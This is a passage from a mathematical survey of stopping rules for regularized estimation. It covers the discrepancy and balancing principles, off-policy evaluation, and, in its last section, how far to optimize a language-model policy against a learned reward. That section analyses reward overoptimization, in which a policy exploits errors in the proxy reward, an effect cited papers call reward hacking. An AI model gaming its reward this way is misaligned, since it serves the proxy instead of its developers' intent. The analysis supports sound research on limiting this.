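and it needs three conditions. The rule must start at about step √D, the threshold must be within a constant times √D·δ² of Dδ², and the singular values must shrink like a power of i. With power-law decay, running √D steps too far changes the noise variance only by a constant factor, provided that the best stopping point is itself beyond √D. With exponential decay it can be disastrous. If λᵢ = e^(−0.1i) and D = 10,000, the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of e²⁰, nearly 500 million.

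In truncated SVD, a rule based on prediction error can work for reconstruction error because the missing components all have smaller singular values than the recovered ones. Bias and variance therefore balance no later for prediction than for reconstruction. Landweber iteration lacks this property because it never recovers any component completely. If the first component of x is very large, the small part still missing can dominate the prediction bias for a long time. The rule then lets the iteration continue to remove that part, while noise accumulates in the components with small singular values.

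For this reason, Blanchard and colleagues prove the full oracle inequality for Landweber iteration only for some truths, roughly those whose later components are not too weak compared with the earlier ones. The bound is larger for other truths, but the stopping rule still attains the best worst-case rate over a range of smoothness levels. This range excludes very smooth truths, because their best stopping point comes too early.

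A simulation shows how far apart the two balance points can be. *EarlyStopping* (Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package with residual-based stopping rules for several iterative methods. Users can enter the true x, which lets the package compare each stopping point with the ideal one. Ziebell and colleagues repeated the Landweber experiment of Blanchard and colleagues in 500 runs, with D = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and the threshold Dδ² = 1. Squared bias and variance balanced at the following points.

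| Truth | Balance for prediction error | Balance for reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | step 42 | step 29 |
| Smooth | step 312 | step 244 |
| Rough | step 1,074 | step 1,185 |

For the two smoother truths, a rule that perfectly balanced the prediction error would run too long to give the best reconstruction. In the original experiment, the actual rule usually stopped before the prediction balance, which brought it closer to the reconstruction balance for these two. For the rough truth, it stopped at about half the ideal number of steps, but this added little error because the error curve is flat there. Blanchard and colleagues found that the error was rarely more than twice the smallest possible, except for very smooth truths, where the stopping point varied widely.

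### Regression, boosting and regression trees

The same ideas apply to learning a function f from examples. In regression, each of n observations pairs an input x with an output, which is f(x) plus noise of variance σ². Kernel regression estimates f using similarity functions, called kernels, centred at the observed inputs. Gradient descent on the squared error is then Landweber iteration, with n replacing D and the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by n, replacing the squared singular values.

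A short calculation gives the accuracy that a good stopping rule should achieve. Suppose that the eigenvalues shrink like j^(−α), with α > 1, and that f satisfies a source condition with exponent r, where a larger r means a smoother f. Recovering m components leaves out a part of f with a squared size of about m^(−2rα) and adds a noise variance of σ²m/n. The two balance when m is about n^(1/(2rα+1)), and the squared prediction error is then of order

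n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)).

With α = 2, this is n^(−2/3) for r = 1/2 and n^(−1/3) for r = 1/8. When r = 1/8, gradient descent needs about n^(4/3) steps, which is more than the number of observations.

Yuan Yao, Lorenzo Rosasco and Andrea Caponnetto analysed early stopping for this kind of gradient descent in 2007. Their rule fixes the number of steps in advance from the sample size and the assumed smoothness of f. It does not use the residual, so it cannot correct a wrong assumption about r.

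Garvesh Raskutti, Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu proposed a rule in 2014 that removes part of this dependence. It uses the eigenvalues λ̂ⱼ of the observed similarity matrix, which determine how much noise the kernel can fit. Let η be the sum of the step sizes so far. Up to constants, the noise variance is (σ²/n)·Σmin(1, ηλ̂ⱼ), and the squared bias is at most 1/η if f has norm 1 in the kernel's function space. The rule stops when the variance exceeds this bound on the squared bias. As Celisse and Wahl (2021) explain in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, the rule adapts to α but not to r, because it assumes r = 1/2. It attains the rate n^(−α/(α+1)), which is the best possible for r = 1/2, but it does not stop earlier when f is smoother. The rule does not use the observed outputs, so two data sets with the same inputs and the same σ² have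 the same stopping time.

Celisse and Wahl study the discrepancy principle instead, because the residual depends on the outputs. They prove that the ordinary residual is enough to reach the best possible rate when that rate is slow, but that faster rates require a smoothed residual. This is because the average squared residual varies by about σ²√(2/n), so a rule based on it cannot reliably push the squared error below the order of n^(−1/2). If 2rα ≤ 1, the best possible rate is no faster than n^(−1/2), so this limit does not prevent the rule from reaching it. Since α > 1, the target functions in this case have r < 1/2 and generally lie outside the kernel's function space, which Celisse and Wahl call the hard learning scenario.

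A smoothed residual gives less weight to directions with small eigenvalues, which contain most of the noise and little of a smooth f. For example, with 10,000 components and weights of 1/i², the weighted noise fluctuates by about 1.5 times the variance of a single component, compared with 141 times for the unweighted sum. Smoothing also gives less weight to any signal in those directions, so heavy smoothing works best for smooth functions.

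Boosting combines many simple predictors step by step, and it too starts to fit noise if it runs too long. In one version for linear models with p input variables, each step adds the variable most correlated with the current residual and then refits all the variables chosen so far. The discrepancy principle also works here, but it needs an estimate of the noise. Ziebell and colleagues describe an alternative by Kück and co-authors (2023) that doesn't need this estimate. It stops when the next step would reduce the squared residual by less than the fraction 4K·log(2p/a)/n, where K is a tuning constant and a is the accepted probability of failure. With n = p = 1,000, K = 1.2 and a = 0.05, this fraction is about 5%. If only a few variables matter, the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

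The package also covers regression trees, which repeatedly split the data into groups and predict the average of each group. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and 30 input variables, of which only four mattered, the discrepancy principle used the true σ² to determine when the tree stopped growing. The smallest error at any stage of growth was typically about 90% of the error at the stopping point.

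### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method needs far fewer steps than Landweber iteration. After k steps, its residual is the smallest that any linear combination of Aᵀy, (AᵀA)Aᵀy, …, (AᵀA)^(k−1)Aᵀy can attain. The Landweber iterate after k steps is one such combination, so its residual is at least as large. But the coefficients that minimize the residual depend on the data, including their noise, so the error no longer splits neatly into a bias and a variance.

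Hucker and Reiß replace these with two random quantities. The first measures the noise that the iterate has fitted, and it grows from zero to the full squared norm of the noise. The second measures what is still missing, and it has an upper bound that shrinks to zero. The squared prediction error is at most twice their sum. For a squared residual threshold of κ and Gaussian noise, the squared prediction error at stopping is on average at most a constant times

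(smallest expected sum of the two quantities) + √D·δ² + |κ − Dδ²|.

The last two terms are the same as for truncated SVD, but the comparison is weaker because the first term is only an upper bound on the error of the best iterate. Hucker and Reiß have no such inequality for the reconstruction error, but they do prove the best possible worst-case rates for it if the singular values shrink like i^(−p) with p > 1/2 and the ideal number of recovered components lies between about √D and D.

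Because each step reduces the residual so much, stopping at a whole step can overshoot the threshold. Hucker and Reiß therefore take a weighted average of the last two iterates, chosen so that the squared residual equals the threshold. If the squared residual falls from 1.3 to 0.9 and the threshold is 1, the rule returns the midpoint of the two iterates. This requires almost no extra computation.

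### Stopping on a validation set

In practice, most machine-learning developers instead set aside part of the data as a validation set, train on the rest, and stop when the validation error has not improved for some time. Ziebell and colleagues note that the major software libraries include this method, although it has few theoretical guarantees when used to stop during training.

Choosing an iterate by its validation error does not require knowing the noise level. For a new observation, the average squared difference between the output and the estimate is the noise variance σ² plus the squared prediction error. Since σ² is the same for every iterate, it does not affect which one looks best. Comparing two iterates on the same validation set is also more precise than measuring the error of either one. With σ = 1 and 1,000 validation points, the noise changes each average squared error by about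 0.045. If the two iterates' predictions typically differ by 0.1, the noise changes the gap between their errors by only about 0.006.

The method needs enough data to hold some out for validation, and the validation set must be independent of the training set. These conditions often fail in inverse problems, where the data may be a single photograph or scan whose parts depend strongly on one another.

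Even with plenty of data, a validation set controls only the prediction error, and only for inputs like those it contains. Suppose that the same device takes a second, independent set of measurements. The average squared misfit between these and the prediction Axₖ is

Dδ² + Σλᵢ²(xₖ,ᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where xₖ,ᵢ is component i of the iterate. The weights λᵢ² are the same as in the residual, so an error in fine detail barely affects the result. In regression this is usually acceptable because prediction is the goal. For a blurred photograph it is a serious limitation, since the new measurements are just as blurred as the old ones. Taking more of them reduces the noise in the comparison but leaves the weights unchanged. To check the reconstruction error directly, one would need measurements of x itself.

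## How does the balancing principle work without a residual?

The balancing principle compares the iterates with one another instead of with the data. All iterates estimate the same x, so if two of them lie further apart than noise could cause, at least one must still have a large approximation error. Oleg Lepskii proposed the principle around 1990 for estimating a curve from noisy observations, and mathematicians later adapted it to inverse problems. Because the rule measures distances between the iterates, it addresses the reconstruction error directly, which neither the residual nor a validation set can do.

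### The rule and its proof

Suppose that the error of each iterate, up to some last step N, satisfies

‖xₖ − x‖ ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k).

Here φ(k) bounds the approximation error and never increases with k. The user does not know φ(k) because it depends on x. The noise error is bounded by ψ(k), which never decreases with k and which the user has to know. For noise of size at most δ, one can take ψ(k) = √k · δ for Landweber iteration and ψ(k) = δ/λₖ for truncated SVD.

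The rule chooses the smallest k for which

‖xₖ − xⱼ‖ ≤ 4ψ(j) for every later j up to N.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let k* be the first step at which φ ≤ ψ, and assume that k* ≤ N.

1. From k* on, φ(j) is at most ψ(j), because φ can only fall and ψ can only rise. Every iterate xⱼ with j ≥ k* therefore has an error of at most 2ψ(j).
2. The distance between x_k* and a later xⱼ is at most 2ψ(k*) + 2ψ(j), which is at most 4ψ(j). So k* passes the test, and the rule chooses k* or an earlier step.
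3. The chosen iterate also passed the test, so it lies within 4ψ(k*) of x_k*. Since x_k* lies within 2ψ(k*) of x, the error of the chosen iterate is at most 6ψ(k*).

This bound is close to the best available. At k* and later, φ + ψ is at least ψ(k*). At earlier steps, φ is larger than ψ(k* − 1). If ψ grows by at most a factor q per step, then φ + ψ is at least ψ(k*)/q everywhere, so the error of the chosen iterate is at most 6q times the smallest value of φ + ψ.

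The following invented example has six iterates, and the unknown is a single number, x = 10. The user sees only the columns for ψ and the iterate.

| k | φ(k) | ψ(k) | Iterate | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 8 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

The first iterate fails because it is 4.2 away from the second, more than the limit of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The second iterate is 2.3, 4.1, 1.2 and 8.7 away from the later ones, within the respective limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the rule chooses k = 2. The second iterate's error is 3.7. Since φ first drops below ψ at k* = 4, the proof guarantees an error of at most 6 × 2 = 12. The smallest value of φ + ψ is 3.

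For Landweber iteration, the balancing principle attains the same optimal rates as the discrepancy principle, and neither needs the exponent ν or the size ρ in the source condition. The approximation error after k steps is at most a constant times ρk^(−ν/2), and setting this bound equal to √k · δ gives the optimal rate. For Tikhonov regularization, the balancing principle keeps the optimal rate up to ν = 2, while the discrepancy principle keeps it only up to ν = 1, because the balancing principle compares the iterates directly rather than through A.

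Comparing iterates cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every iterate in the table were larger by 5, the distances between them would stay the same and the rule would again choose k = 2. The theorem would still hold, but φ would have to include the extra 5, which would move k* to 6 and raise the guarantee from 12 to 48.

### What the rule costs

The discrepancy principle can stop at the first iterate that passes its test, but the balancing principle has to compute iterates beyond the one it chooses, including very noisy ones, before it can choose. With Landweber iteration, one can at least limit the comparisons by testing only steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Fourteen stored iterates then cover 8,192 steps, and ψ grows by only a factor of √2 from one to the next.

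Bauer (2010), in *Parameter Choice by Fast Balancing*, reduces the computation further for Tikhonov regularization. Fast balancing compares each solution with only the next one or the next few, and stops at the first that passes. In the example above, it would choose k = 2 after computing three iterates instead of six. The proof requires the approximation error to shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step. Without this condition, two neighbouring solutions might agree only because x has no components in the range between them, even though later solutions would recover much more of x. Bauer reports that in large numerical experiments the results were almost indistinguishable from those of the full rule.

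A second difficulty is that the constant 4 makes the proof work but is often far too cautious. In the earlier Landweber example with A = diag(1, 0.5, 0.1), the discrepancy principle stopped at step 87 with an error of 0.13. The results below are for the balancing principle on the same example, applied to steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with ψ(k) = √k · δ and different constants in place of 4.

| Constant | Chosen step | Error |
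|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 0.39 |

With the constant from the proof, the rule stops almost immediately, partly because √k · δ overstates the noise error. At step 512 the formula gives 1.30, but the noise error in this problem can never exceed δ/0.1 ≈ 0.57. A smaller constant does much better here, but the proof doesn't cover it, and the data don't show which constant is best.

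Random noise creates a third drawback. In this case ψ(k) is usually the root-mean-square noise error, which the actual noise error sometimes exceeds. The rule compares each iterate with all later ones, so a single unusually large noise error among them can make it reject a good iterate. If the limits are τ times as large as before, the probability of this happening in any of N comparisons is at most about N · exp(−τ²/4), up to a constant. For N = 100, keeping this below 1% requires a τ of about 6. Such mistakes are also serious, since the late iterates have by far the largest errors. The standard proofs therefore let τ grow as δ shrinks, which multiplies the variance in their bound by an extra factor of log(1/δ). For δ = 10⁻⁶, this factor is about 14.

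Users of the method do not see this loss in practice, and *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice* (Bauer, 2010) offers an explanation for truncated SVD. It treats the components of x as random too, with typical sizes that follow a power law. Iterates well before the best one then almost always differ clearly from their neighbours, so the rule rarely stops much too early, even with a small, fixed constant. Comparing only nearby iterates also limits the effect of a late outlier. Bauer proves an oracle inequality without the logarithm under these assumptions. It is weaker than the usual kind because it averages over x as well as the noise, so the rule can still do badly for particular x.

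The same paper shows how to estimate ψ when the user doesn't know it. Given two independent measurements of the same x, one can run the method on both and subtract the results. For a linear method the approximation errors cancel, so the difference at step k contains only noise, and its size gives an estimate of ψ(k). Bauer finds that two measurements are enough for the same kind of guarantee, but with worse constants.

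### Where it agrees with the discrepancy principle

The two principles look quite different, but in one important case they are the same rule. Jahn (2022), in *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty*, studies truncated SVD with white noise in infinitely many data components, the case in which Morozov's rule has no meaning. The paper's modified discrepancy principle uses only the first m components at a time. For each m, it finds the smallest k for which

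√(yₖ₊₁² + … + yₘ²) ≤ τ√m · δ,

and it then takes the largest of these k over all m.

Suppose A is the identity, so the data are x plus noise. The iterate xₖ then consists of the first k data values followed by zeros, and the left-hand side is the distance between xₖ and xₘ. On the right, √m · δ is the root-mean-square noise error of xₘ. The condition therefore requires the distance from xₖ to every later xₘ to be at most τ times the noise error of xₘ, which is the balancing principle with τ in place of 4. Jahn proves that the two rules always choose the same k.

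When A is not the identity, the modified discrepancy principle measures the distance between Axₖ and Axₘ, while the balancing principle measures the distance between xₖ and xₘ. The second is the relevant distance for reconstruction, but its noise is much harder to control. In the data, the noise in m components is a sum of m equally large random terms, whose average fluctuates less as m grows. Reconstruction divides these terms by λᵢ², so the last few can dominate the sum.

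In a counterexample by Jahn, λᵢ² = e^(−i) and the true x is zero. The last component then contributes about 63% of the total noise variance at every step, and the noise does not average out. For any fixed τ, the probability that the rule returns an answer with an error of at least 1 does not vanish as the noise level δ goes to zero. For exponentially ill-posed problems, τ therefore has to grow as δ shrinks. The problem is mostly theoretical if τ is large, though. In this example, the lower bound on the failure probability is about 0.3% for τ = 1.1 but only about 10⁻²⁷ for τ = 4.

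Jahn also compared the rules on standard test problems with 5,000 data components, using τ = 1.5 for the modified discrepancy principle and τ = 4 for balancing. The third rule was early stopping at the threshold √D · δ, without a minimum number of steps. The table gives average errors for some cases.

| Test problem and noise level | Modified discrepancy | Balancing | Early stopping | Best possible |
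|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative, 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Gravity, 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gravity, 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 | 0.039 | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.025 |
| Heat, 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 | 0.18 | 84 | 0.11 |

In the gravity problem, early stopping has enormous average errors because it sometimes runs much too long and the singular values shrink very fast. The balancing principle and the modified discrepancy principle are stable and perform almost equally well. In theory, balancing should come closer to the best reconstruction, but it usually stopped near the point that is best for prediction. In another test problem at noise level 10⁻⁶, balancing kept 25 components on average and the modified discrepancy principle kept 26, while the best reconstruction needed 34. Jahn suspects that the large constant in the balancing principle is responsible, but found smaller constants less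 stable. Both rules require a series of estimates, so early stopping still takes much less computation.

### One choice for two kinds of error

In supervised learning, a user may want both to predict outputs and to reconstruct their unknown cause. Suppose the observed outputs are noisy values of a function f = Ah, where h is the cause. In kernel regression, the error in h corresponds to the error in f measured in the norm of the kernel's function space. This norm gives much more weight to fine detail than the prediction error does.

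As in inverse problems, a validation set controls only the prediction error, so the estimate it selects may be poor for reconstruction. For any given smoothness of f, some regularization strength attains the best rate for both errors. But as Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke (2019) explain in *Lepskiĭ Principle in Supervised Learning*, a whole range of strengths might be nearly optimal for prediction, with only a small part of that range also good for reconstruction. The validation set gives no reason to choose a strength from that part.

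Their solution is a balancing principle with a combined distance. Let μ be the regularization strength, so that a smaller μ means less regularization. To compare the estimate for μ with the one for a smaller strength μ′, the rule computes

(average squared difference between their predictions at the observed inputs) + μ′ · (squared distance in the function-space norm).

The rule then chooses the largest μ whose estimate agrees with those for all smaller strengths, to within a multiple of their noise error. Both terms in the sum are non-negative, so a bound on the sum also bounds each term. If the sum is at most μ′F² for some F, the predictions differ by at most √μ′ · F and the distance in the function-space norm is at most F. The proof above then applies with the same constants, 4 and 6, and gives an oracle-type inequality for both errors at once.

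The resulting rates are the best possible apart from a power of log log n, where n is the number of observations. The rule can be used without knowing the smoothness of f or how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. In a typical case, 100 times as many observations reduce the prediction error by a factor of about 6.3 and the reconstruction error by a factor of about 2.5. The user still has to supply bounds on the noise. The rest of the noise term comes from the observed inputs, which determine how many directions an estimate with strength μ can fit.

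The fully data-driven version has very large constants. The constant 4 becomes 64 times a logarithmic factor, which is about 15 when the failure probability is 5% and the strengths halve at each step. With these settings, the theorem does not apply below about 24,000 observations. A practical version would need a much smaller constant, chosen by experiment.

### Estimating the value of a policy

The balancing principle reached reinforcement learning through off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. For example, a company might want to estimate the average reward of a new recommendation system before deploying it, using records of the current system's recommendations and the rewards that followed.

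The standard approach is importance weighting. If the new policy takes an action five times as often as the old one, each recorded reward for that action counts five times. The resulting estimate of the new policy's value is correct on average, but large weights make it noisy. In a task with several steps the weights multiply, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024. Reducing the weights makes the estimate less noisy but adds bias. Choosing between such estimates by validation doesn't work, because measuring their error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

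Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply Lepskii's idea instead. Their procedure, SLOPE, orders the estimates from the noisiest to the most biased. Each estimate θ̂ᵢ has a known confidence width CNF(i), which with high probability bounds its random deviation from its own average, and an unknown bias of at most B(i). SLOPE forms the intervals

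θ̂ᵢ ± 2CNF(i)

and goes through the list for as long as all the intervals so far have a point in common. It selects the last estimate before this fails.

In the example with six iterates, SLOPE would start at k = 6 and go backwards. The intervals for k = 6 down to k = 2 all overlap from 6.6 to 7.3, and the interval for k = 1, from 1.6 to 2.6, lies outside that range. SLOPE therefore also selects k = 2. The common range does not contain the true value of 10, but the proof does not require it to.

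For the guarantee, B must rise along the list and CNF must fall, but not too quickly: each width has to be at least κ times the previous one, for some κ between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the selected estimate is at most

6(1 + 1/κ) · minᵢ {B(i) + CNF(i)}.

In the example, κ = 1/2 and the constant is 18, so the error is bounded by 54, while the actual error is 3.7. (The proof for iterates above gives the slightly better constant 6/κ.) The minimum is over bounds on the errors, so SLOPE's error may exceed this multiple of the best estimate's actual error.

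Su and colleagues tested SLOPE in two settings. In the first, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, such as a price or a dose, and the recorded actions almost never match the new policy's exactly. The estimate therefore uses all recorded actions within a distance h of the new policy's action. If rewards change by at most L per unit of action, the bias is at most about Lh, while the noise is of order 1/√(nh) for n records. Balancing the two gives an error of order (L/n)^(1/3), and SLOPE attains this rate up to a log log n term without knowing L. In simulations with seven values of h, SLOPE did better overall than any fixed value. When it could choose only between h = 1/4 and h = 1/32, it used 1/4 with few data and switched to 1/32 as the data increased.

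The second setting is reinforcement learning with several steps. Each estimate applies importance weights for some number of steps, then uses a learned model to predict the remaining reward. Here κ = 1/(1 + γp), where p is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and γ is the discount factor per step. With p = 10 and γ = 0.9, the constant in the guarantee is 66.

The experiments covered 106 conditions in four simulated environments, with 100 repetitions each. SLOPE was significantly more accurate than MAGIC, the only earlier selection method for this problem, in 25% of the conditions and significantly less accurate in 16%. The other 59% showed no significant difference, so the advantage is real but modest. In a separate 22-step task, where two steps of weighting are ideal, SLOPE chose two in 90% of the runs with 500 recorded episodes. The implementation set CNF to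 twice the estimated standard deviation, so the intervals extend four standard deviations on each side.

SLOPE chooses among estimates of one fixed policy's value and does not choose a policy. It is restricted in this way because the balancing principle treats disagreement between estimates as a sign of bias, which is valid only if they all estimate the same quantity. Two policies along an optimization path generally have different true values, so a gap between their estimated values may be entirely real.

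### Later uses in reinforcement learning

Later work has mostly applied the rule to other ways of evaluating a policy. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, consider health apps that send prompts or recommend treatments to people whose full condition the app cannot observe. They apply importance weights only to a person's most recent actions and use Lepskii's method to choose how many. In a simple simulation with 100 to 900 people, the error was close to that of the best fixed number. In small samples it was noticeably worse than when the number was based on how quickly the effects of past actions fade, but users rarely know how quickly they fade. In a simulation of insulin treatment with hourly decisions, the best estimates used the last 8 to 11 hours of actions, and the rule again performed reasonably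 well. Hu and Wager used intervals of only one standard deviation on each side, a quarter as wide as those in the SLOPE experiments, so users still have to choose the constant by judgement.

George Tucker and Jonathan Lee refined SLOPE into SLOPE++ in 2021, which needs a slightly weaker assumption about the order of the estimates. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) uses SLOPE++ for problems with very many actions, where the estimate describes each action by a few features and the rule chooses which features to include. But the estimates still need an order, and *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) argues that this makes SLOPE impractical for choosing between different kinds of estimators, since it may be hard to tell which has less variance. The rule is much better suited to a single method with one adjustable setting.

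The balancing principle comes closest to choosing a policy in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021), which looks for a good policy using only recorded data. Several models of the reward, from simple to complex, each give an estimate of a policy's value. Simple models have more bias and complex ones more noise, so a version of SLOPE uses the balancing principle to select which model's estimate to use for a given policy.

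## Do the parts of an inverse problem have counterparts in reward optimization?

Fitting the proxy reward r̂ and optimizing a policy against it are separate problems. The first is an inverse problem in the usual sense, and the classical stopping rules apply to it with some changes. The second lacks the residual that the discrepancy principle requires.

| Inverse problem | Fitting the reward | Optimizing the policy |
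|---|---|---|
| Unknown x | True reward r | Policy with the highest true reward |
| Data y | Recorded choices between answers | Proxy reward r̂ |
| Noise | Chance and mistakes in the choices | Reward error r̂ − r |
| Iterate xₖ | Reward model after k training steps | Policy after k training steps |
| Residual | Recorded choice minus predicted probability | No counterpart |

### Fitting the reward model

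In the first problem, the operator is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the reward gap between two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first. The data value is 1 if the person chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The residual is the data value minus the probability that the current reward model predicts, and the noise is the data value minus the true probability.

The noise in a single comparison is large. With p = 0.88, it is 0.12 when the person makes the likelier choice and −0.88 otherwise. Its variance, p(1 − p), depends on the unknown r, but developers can estimate the average variance from repeated judgements. Two people who independently judge the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the noise variance. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the average noise variance is 0.15, and a reward model whose average squared residual on its training data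 is far below 0.15 is fitting noise. This estimate assumes everyone has the same r, so it counts real differences in taste as noise.

The problem is also ill-posed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that comparisons leave the overall level of r undetermined separately for each prompt. Changes in these levels have a singular value of zero. Large gaps in r are hard to measure too. A gap of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so distinguishing them reliably takes more than a thousand judgements of the same pair.

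Reward models usually minimize the logistic loss instead of the squared residual. The logistic loss is the average of −log(predicted probability of the recorded choice), and early stopping matters even more with it. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with more parameters than observations. If gradient descent never stops, the parameters grow without limit, the predicted probabilities on the training data approach 0 and 1, and the expected loss on new data becomes infinite. In a reward model, the score gaps would correspondingly keep growing. With a well-chosen stopping time, the expected loss instead approaches the smallest possible value as the number of observations grows.

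One theorem by Wu and colleagues uses a logistic version of the discrepancy principle. Gradient descent stops at the first step where the training loss is no larger than that of the true parameters. The true parameters' loss corresponds to the noise level, but it is unknown in practice. It depends on the true gaps, averaging 0.69 if they are all 0 and 0.37 if they are all 2. Wu and colleagues therefore present the result as a guarantee for an ideally tuned stopping time, not as a usable rule. In practice, developers can instead hold out some of the comparisons as a validation set and use it to decide when to stop.

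Some labels are wrong for reasons that the Bradley–Terry model does not cover, such as inattention or deliberate falsification. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, model such errors by adding a separate noise term to the reward gap in each comparison. They fit these terms together with r̂ and penalize their total size with weight λ. Solving for the noise terms caps the size of each residual at λ. With λ = 0.7, a choice that the model gives a probability of only 5% influences the fit as if its residual were 0.7 instead of 0.95.

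Stopping this first stage well gives a more accurate r̂. It does not settle how far to optimize a policy against it.

### Early stopping as a KL penalty

In the second stage r̂ is fixed, and a computer can evaluate it for any answer. The simplest algorithm to analyse is mirror ascent. From the current policy πⱼ, each step moves to the policy π that maximizes

η · (average of r̂ under π) − KL(π, πⱼ),

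where η is the step size. This is the KL-penalized problem with πⱼ as the reference policy, so its solution is proportional to πⱼ(a) · exp(η r̂(a)). Each step multiplies the probabilities by the same factor and rescales them. After k steps from π₀, the policy is therefore

πₖ(a) proportional to π₀(a) · exp(ηk r̂(a)).

This is the tilted policy with optimization strength t = ηk. It also solves the KL-penalized problem with penalty weight β = 1/(ηk) and reference π₀. For example, fifty steps of size 0.1 give the same policy as a penalty of weight 0.2. Early stopping and the penalty are therefore exactly equivalent here, whereas in inverse problems they have similar effects but different filter factors.

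Some algorithms also pull the policy back towards π₀ at every step, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). If the pull has strength α and r̂ is fixed, each step changes t to (1 − αη)t + η. After k steps,

t = [1 − (1 − αη)ᵏ] / α.

The policy moves through the same tilted policies as before, but more slowly with each step, and t never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, t reaches 4.0 after ten steps instead of 5, and its upper limit is 10.

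This formula resembles the filter factor of Landweber iteration, 1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ, with one important difference. In Landweber iteration the rate depends on the singular value, so the well-determined components arrive before most of the noise. Tilting has a single rate for all of r̂. If e = r̂ − r is the reward error, the tilted policy is proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(t r(a)) · exp(t e(a)),

so the true reward and the error enter at the same speed. Early stopping does not filter the error out of r̂. It can help only by keeping the policy away from outputs where the error does harm.

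### How much a bounded error can change the policy

Suppose that the error is at most ε in size for every possible answer. Let π̂ be the tilted policy for r̂ and π* the tilted policy for r, both with penalty weight β. The ratio π̂(a)/π*(a) equals exp(e(a)/β) divided by the average of exp(e/β) under π*. Both the numerator and this average lie between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β), so

|log(π̂(a)/π*(a))| ≤ 2ε/β for every answer a.

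*Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) uses the same kind of inequality in a more general setting. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the bound is 1, so the error changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.05, the factor can be as large as 55. Since β = 1/t, the bound grows in proportion to t, much as the bound on the noise error in Landweber iteration does with the number of steps.

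Even as t grows, however, the average true reward cannot drop more than 2ε below any value it reached earlier, because the average proxy reward never falls along the tilted path and the average true reward always lies within ε of it. If the error is at most 0.1 everywhere, overoptimization can lower the average true reward by at most 0.2.

Severe overoptimization thus requires a large error on at least some outputs. In practice, a uniform bound on the error is not available for a language model, because it would have to cover every possible text, including texts that the reference policy almost never produces.

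### Where real training leaves the path

Language-model developers adjust the network's parameters along an estimated gradient of the average reward instead of using exact mirror ascent. The two methods lead to different policies even in very simple cases.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Mirror ascent changes each score in proportion to r̂(a) minus the current average reward. A gradient step multiplies this change by the answer's current probability, so the scores of rare answers hardly change. Take three answers with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and current probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. Mirror ascent makes the best answer more likely. A small gradient step raises the average reward but makes the best answer less likely, because the score of the common second answer rises more than 20 times as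 fast.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect can be extreme. In its construction, the initial policy gives an optimal answer with probability at least 1/6. Gradient ascent then makes this probability exponentially small while the average reward rises, and the probability takes exponentially many steps to recover. The result holds with exact gradients and with or without a KL penalty towards π₀. Along the tilted path, by contrast, the probability of the highest-scoring answer never falls.

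The number of training steps does not determine t either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the initial policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of these scores. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold, even if the reward model ranks all answers correctly. The same number of steps can therefore mean much stronger optimization with one reward model than with another.

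An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two training methods that should end at the same policy. One method uses reference resets, which replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals. If training converges between resets, each stage multiplies the policy by another factor exp(r̂/β). After i stages, the result is the tilted policy with t = i/β, which a single penalty of weight β/i towards π₀ would also produce.

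They tested this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with either a fixed penalty of 0.06 or a penalty of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. According to the formula, five stages with resets should match the fixed penalty. After about 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No other fixed penalty they tried matched the gold reward reached with resets. Lowering the penalty in stages while keeping π₀ as the reference helped somewhat, but less than resets.

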